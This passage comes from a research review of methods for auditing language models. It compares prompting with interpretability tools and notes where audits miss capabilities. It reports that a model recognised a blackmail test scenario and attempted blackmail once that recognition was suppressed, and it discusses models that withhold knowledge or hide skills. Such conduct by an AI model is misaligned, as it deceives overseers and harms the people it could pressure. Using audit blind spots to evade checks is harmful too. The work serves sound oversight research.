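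When the explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These methods estimate how much the decision would change if each piece of information changed slightly. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each method measures. The unsuccessful readouts mostly reflected which pieces of information the prompt contained and their values, and the model represents all ten pieces whatever rule it follows. The gradient methods reflected which pieces drove the decision. If a model represents many features, a list of those present will consist mainly of features that don't matter to the decision in question.

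They also derive a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, let D and V be the decisions and explanations the agent has already seen, and let W be the tool's output. The best achievable accuracy can rise by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W adds about Y beyond everything else the agent knows, in natural units. If the tool adds 0.02 units, accuracy can improve by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the rule, the tool can add nothing. An exercise that doesn't compare its tools with good prompting may therefore credit the tools with what a question would have revealed.

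#### More expressive readouts

*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports better results for a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This oracle outperformed every other internal method on three benchmarks in which a model keeps a secret, and matched or beat the best prompting method on two of them. In *AuditBench*, such oracles were among the strongest internal tools and improved on ordinary chat for eight of the 14 behaviours, but they did worse than the best external tools.

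These exercises may make internal tools look more effective than they would be on an ordinary model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activity, which may make the hidden behaviour easier to find than one that arose gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether gains on implanted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Speculatively precomputed features would arise through ordinary training, so these success rates don't apply to them directly.

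### Capabilities that leave no trace until someone asks

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a capability is absent because no feature for it appears. Models used the lazy strategy when a question followed a list, so a scan of their activations on the list alone would have found general properties such as "fruit", but no sign that the models could pick out the one item that fits.

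A scan would miss some facts in the same way. Rohweder and colleagues' entity lens ranked the correct currency among its top five words for only 3% of countries, so an auditor who relied on it could badly underestimate what the model can say about currencies when asked.

The Jacobian lens gave an even clearer case. The Anthropic team showed a model passages whose lines all broke at about the same width. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines in the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the prompt asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46 in one example, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions in the passage. More appeared when the prompt asked for the first letter of that number. Swapping the numbers in the lens changed the answers to both questions but not where the model broke its lines.

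The model must have tracked the width in some form to break the lines, so this isn't fully lazy evaluation. When asked, it converted the width into a form it could report or calculate with. But the effect on an auditor is the same as if it were fully lazy, because the lens finds nothing on text that doesn't call for the answer. The researchers accept that the lens could miss a harmful behaviour in this way if training had made the behaviour automatic.

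Some judgements appear before any request. In one prompt, a user says they took either a normal or a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and then that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the lens shows "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" for the overdose. For the same model before its training as an assistant, the lens shows only words about pain in both cases. That training usually computes the loss only on the assistant's replies, so the judgement at the user's words probably comes from losses at later positions or from circuits that those positions also use. The judgement is a good candidate for learned preparation, though the readout alone doesn't show that the later reply depends on it.

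An audit can miss a rare feature even when the model computes it in advance. If a feature is active in one text in 10,000, a scan of 1,000 random texts has a 90% chance of missing it. The auditor would need about 30,000 texts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Choosing texts likely to require the capability is far more efficient than scanning additional neutral texts.

A model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a scenario designed to tempt it, but in 71% of them it stated that the situation was a test. When the Anthropic team deleted the lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model stated this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The deletion may also have changed how the model understood the scenario in other ways. Still, it revealed a tendency that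 prompting alone had not, and showed that a model can hold back because of a feature that its actions don't reveal.

### The order of tests

The evidence favours starting with what the model can do and turning to its internal features when that leaves a question open.

1. **Ask in many ways.** The auditor should request the capability directly, place the question both before and after the material, allow written reasoning, and collect varied text in which the capability might show. In *AuditBench* this kind of variety beat every internal tool, and in *Pando* a faithful explanation made them unnecessary.
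2. **Train on a few good demonstrations.** If prompting fails, this is the strongest available test for a skill, as the password experiments show. The auditor should give a comparable model the same training and test both on different problems. If nobody can demonstrate the skill but someone can recognise a correct answer, reinforcement learning is the next choice, provided the model succeeds occasionally.
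3. **Read the activations while the model works on the task.** Neutral text is a poor place to look. Probes need random-label controls and test data that differ from the training data in many ways, and any readout needs a comparison model without the suspected behaviour. The results are most useful as suggestions for new prompts, so this step often leads back to the beginning.
4. **Change the feature and measure the output on several tasks.** A change that affects none of them leaves the feature unexplained. One that affects reviews but not summaries points to a feature that the model uses on other inputs. If it alters what the model writes while the model continues to deny any such knowledge, the auditor has good evidence that the model is withholding something.
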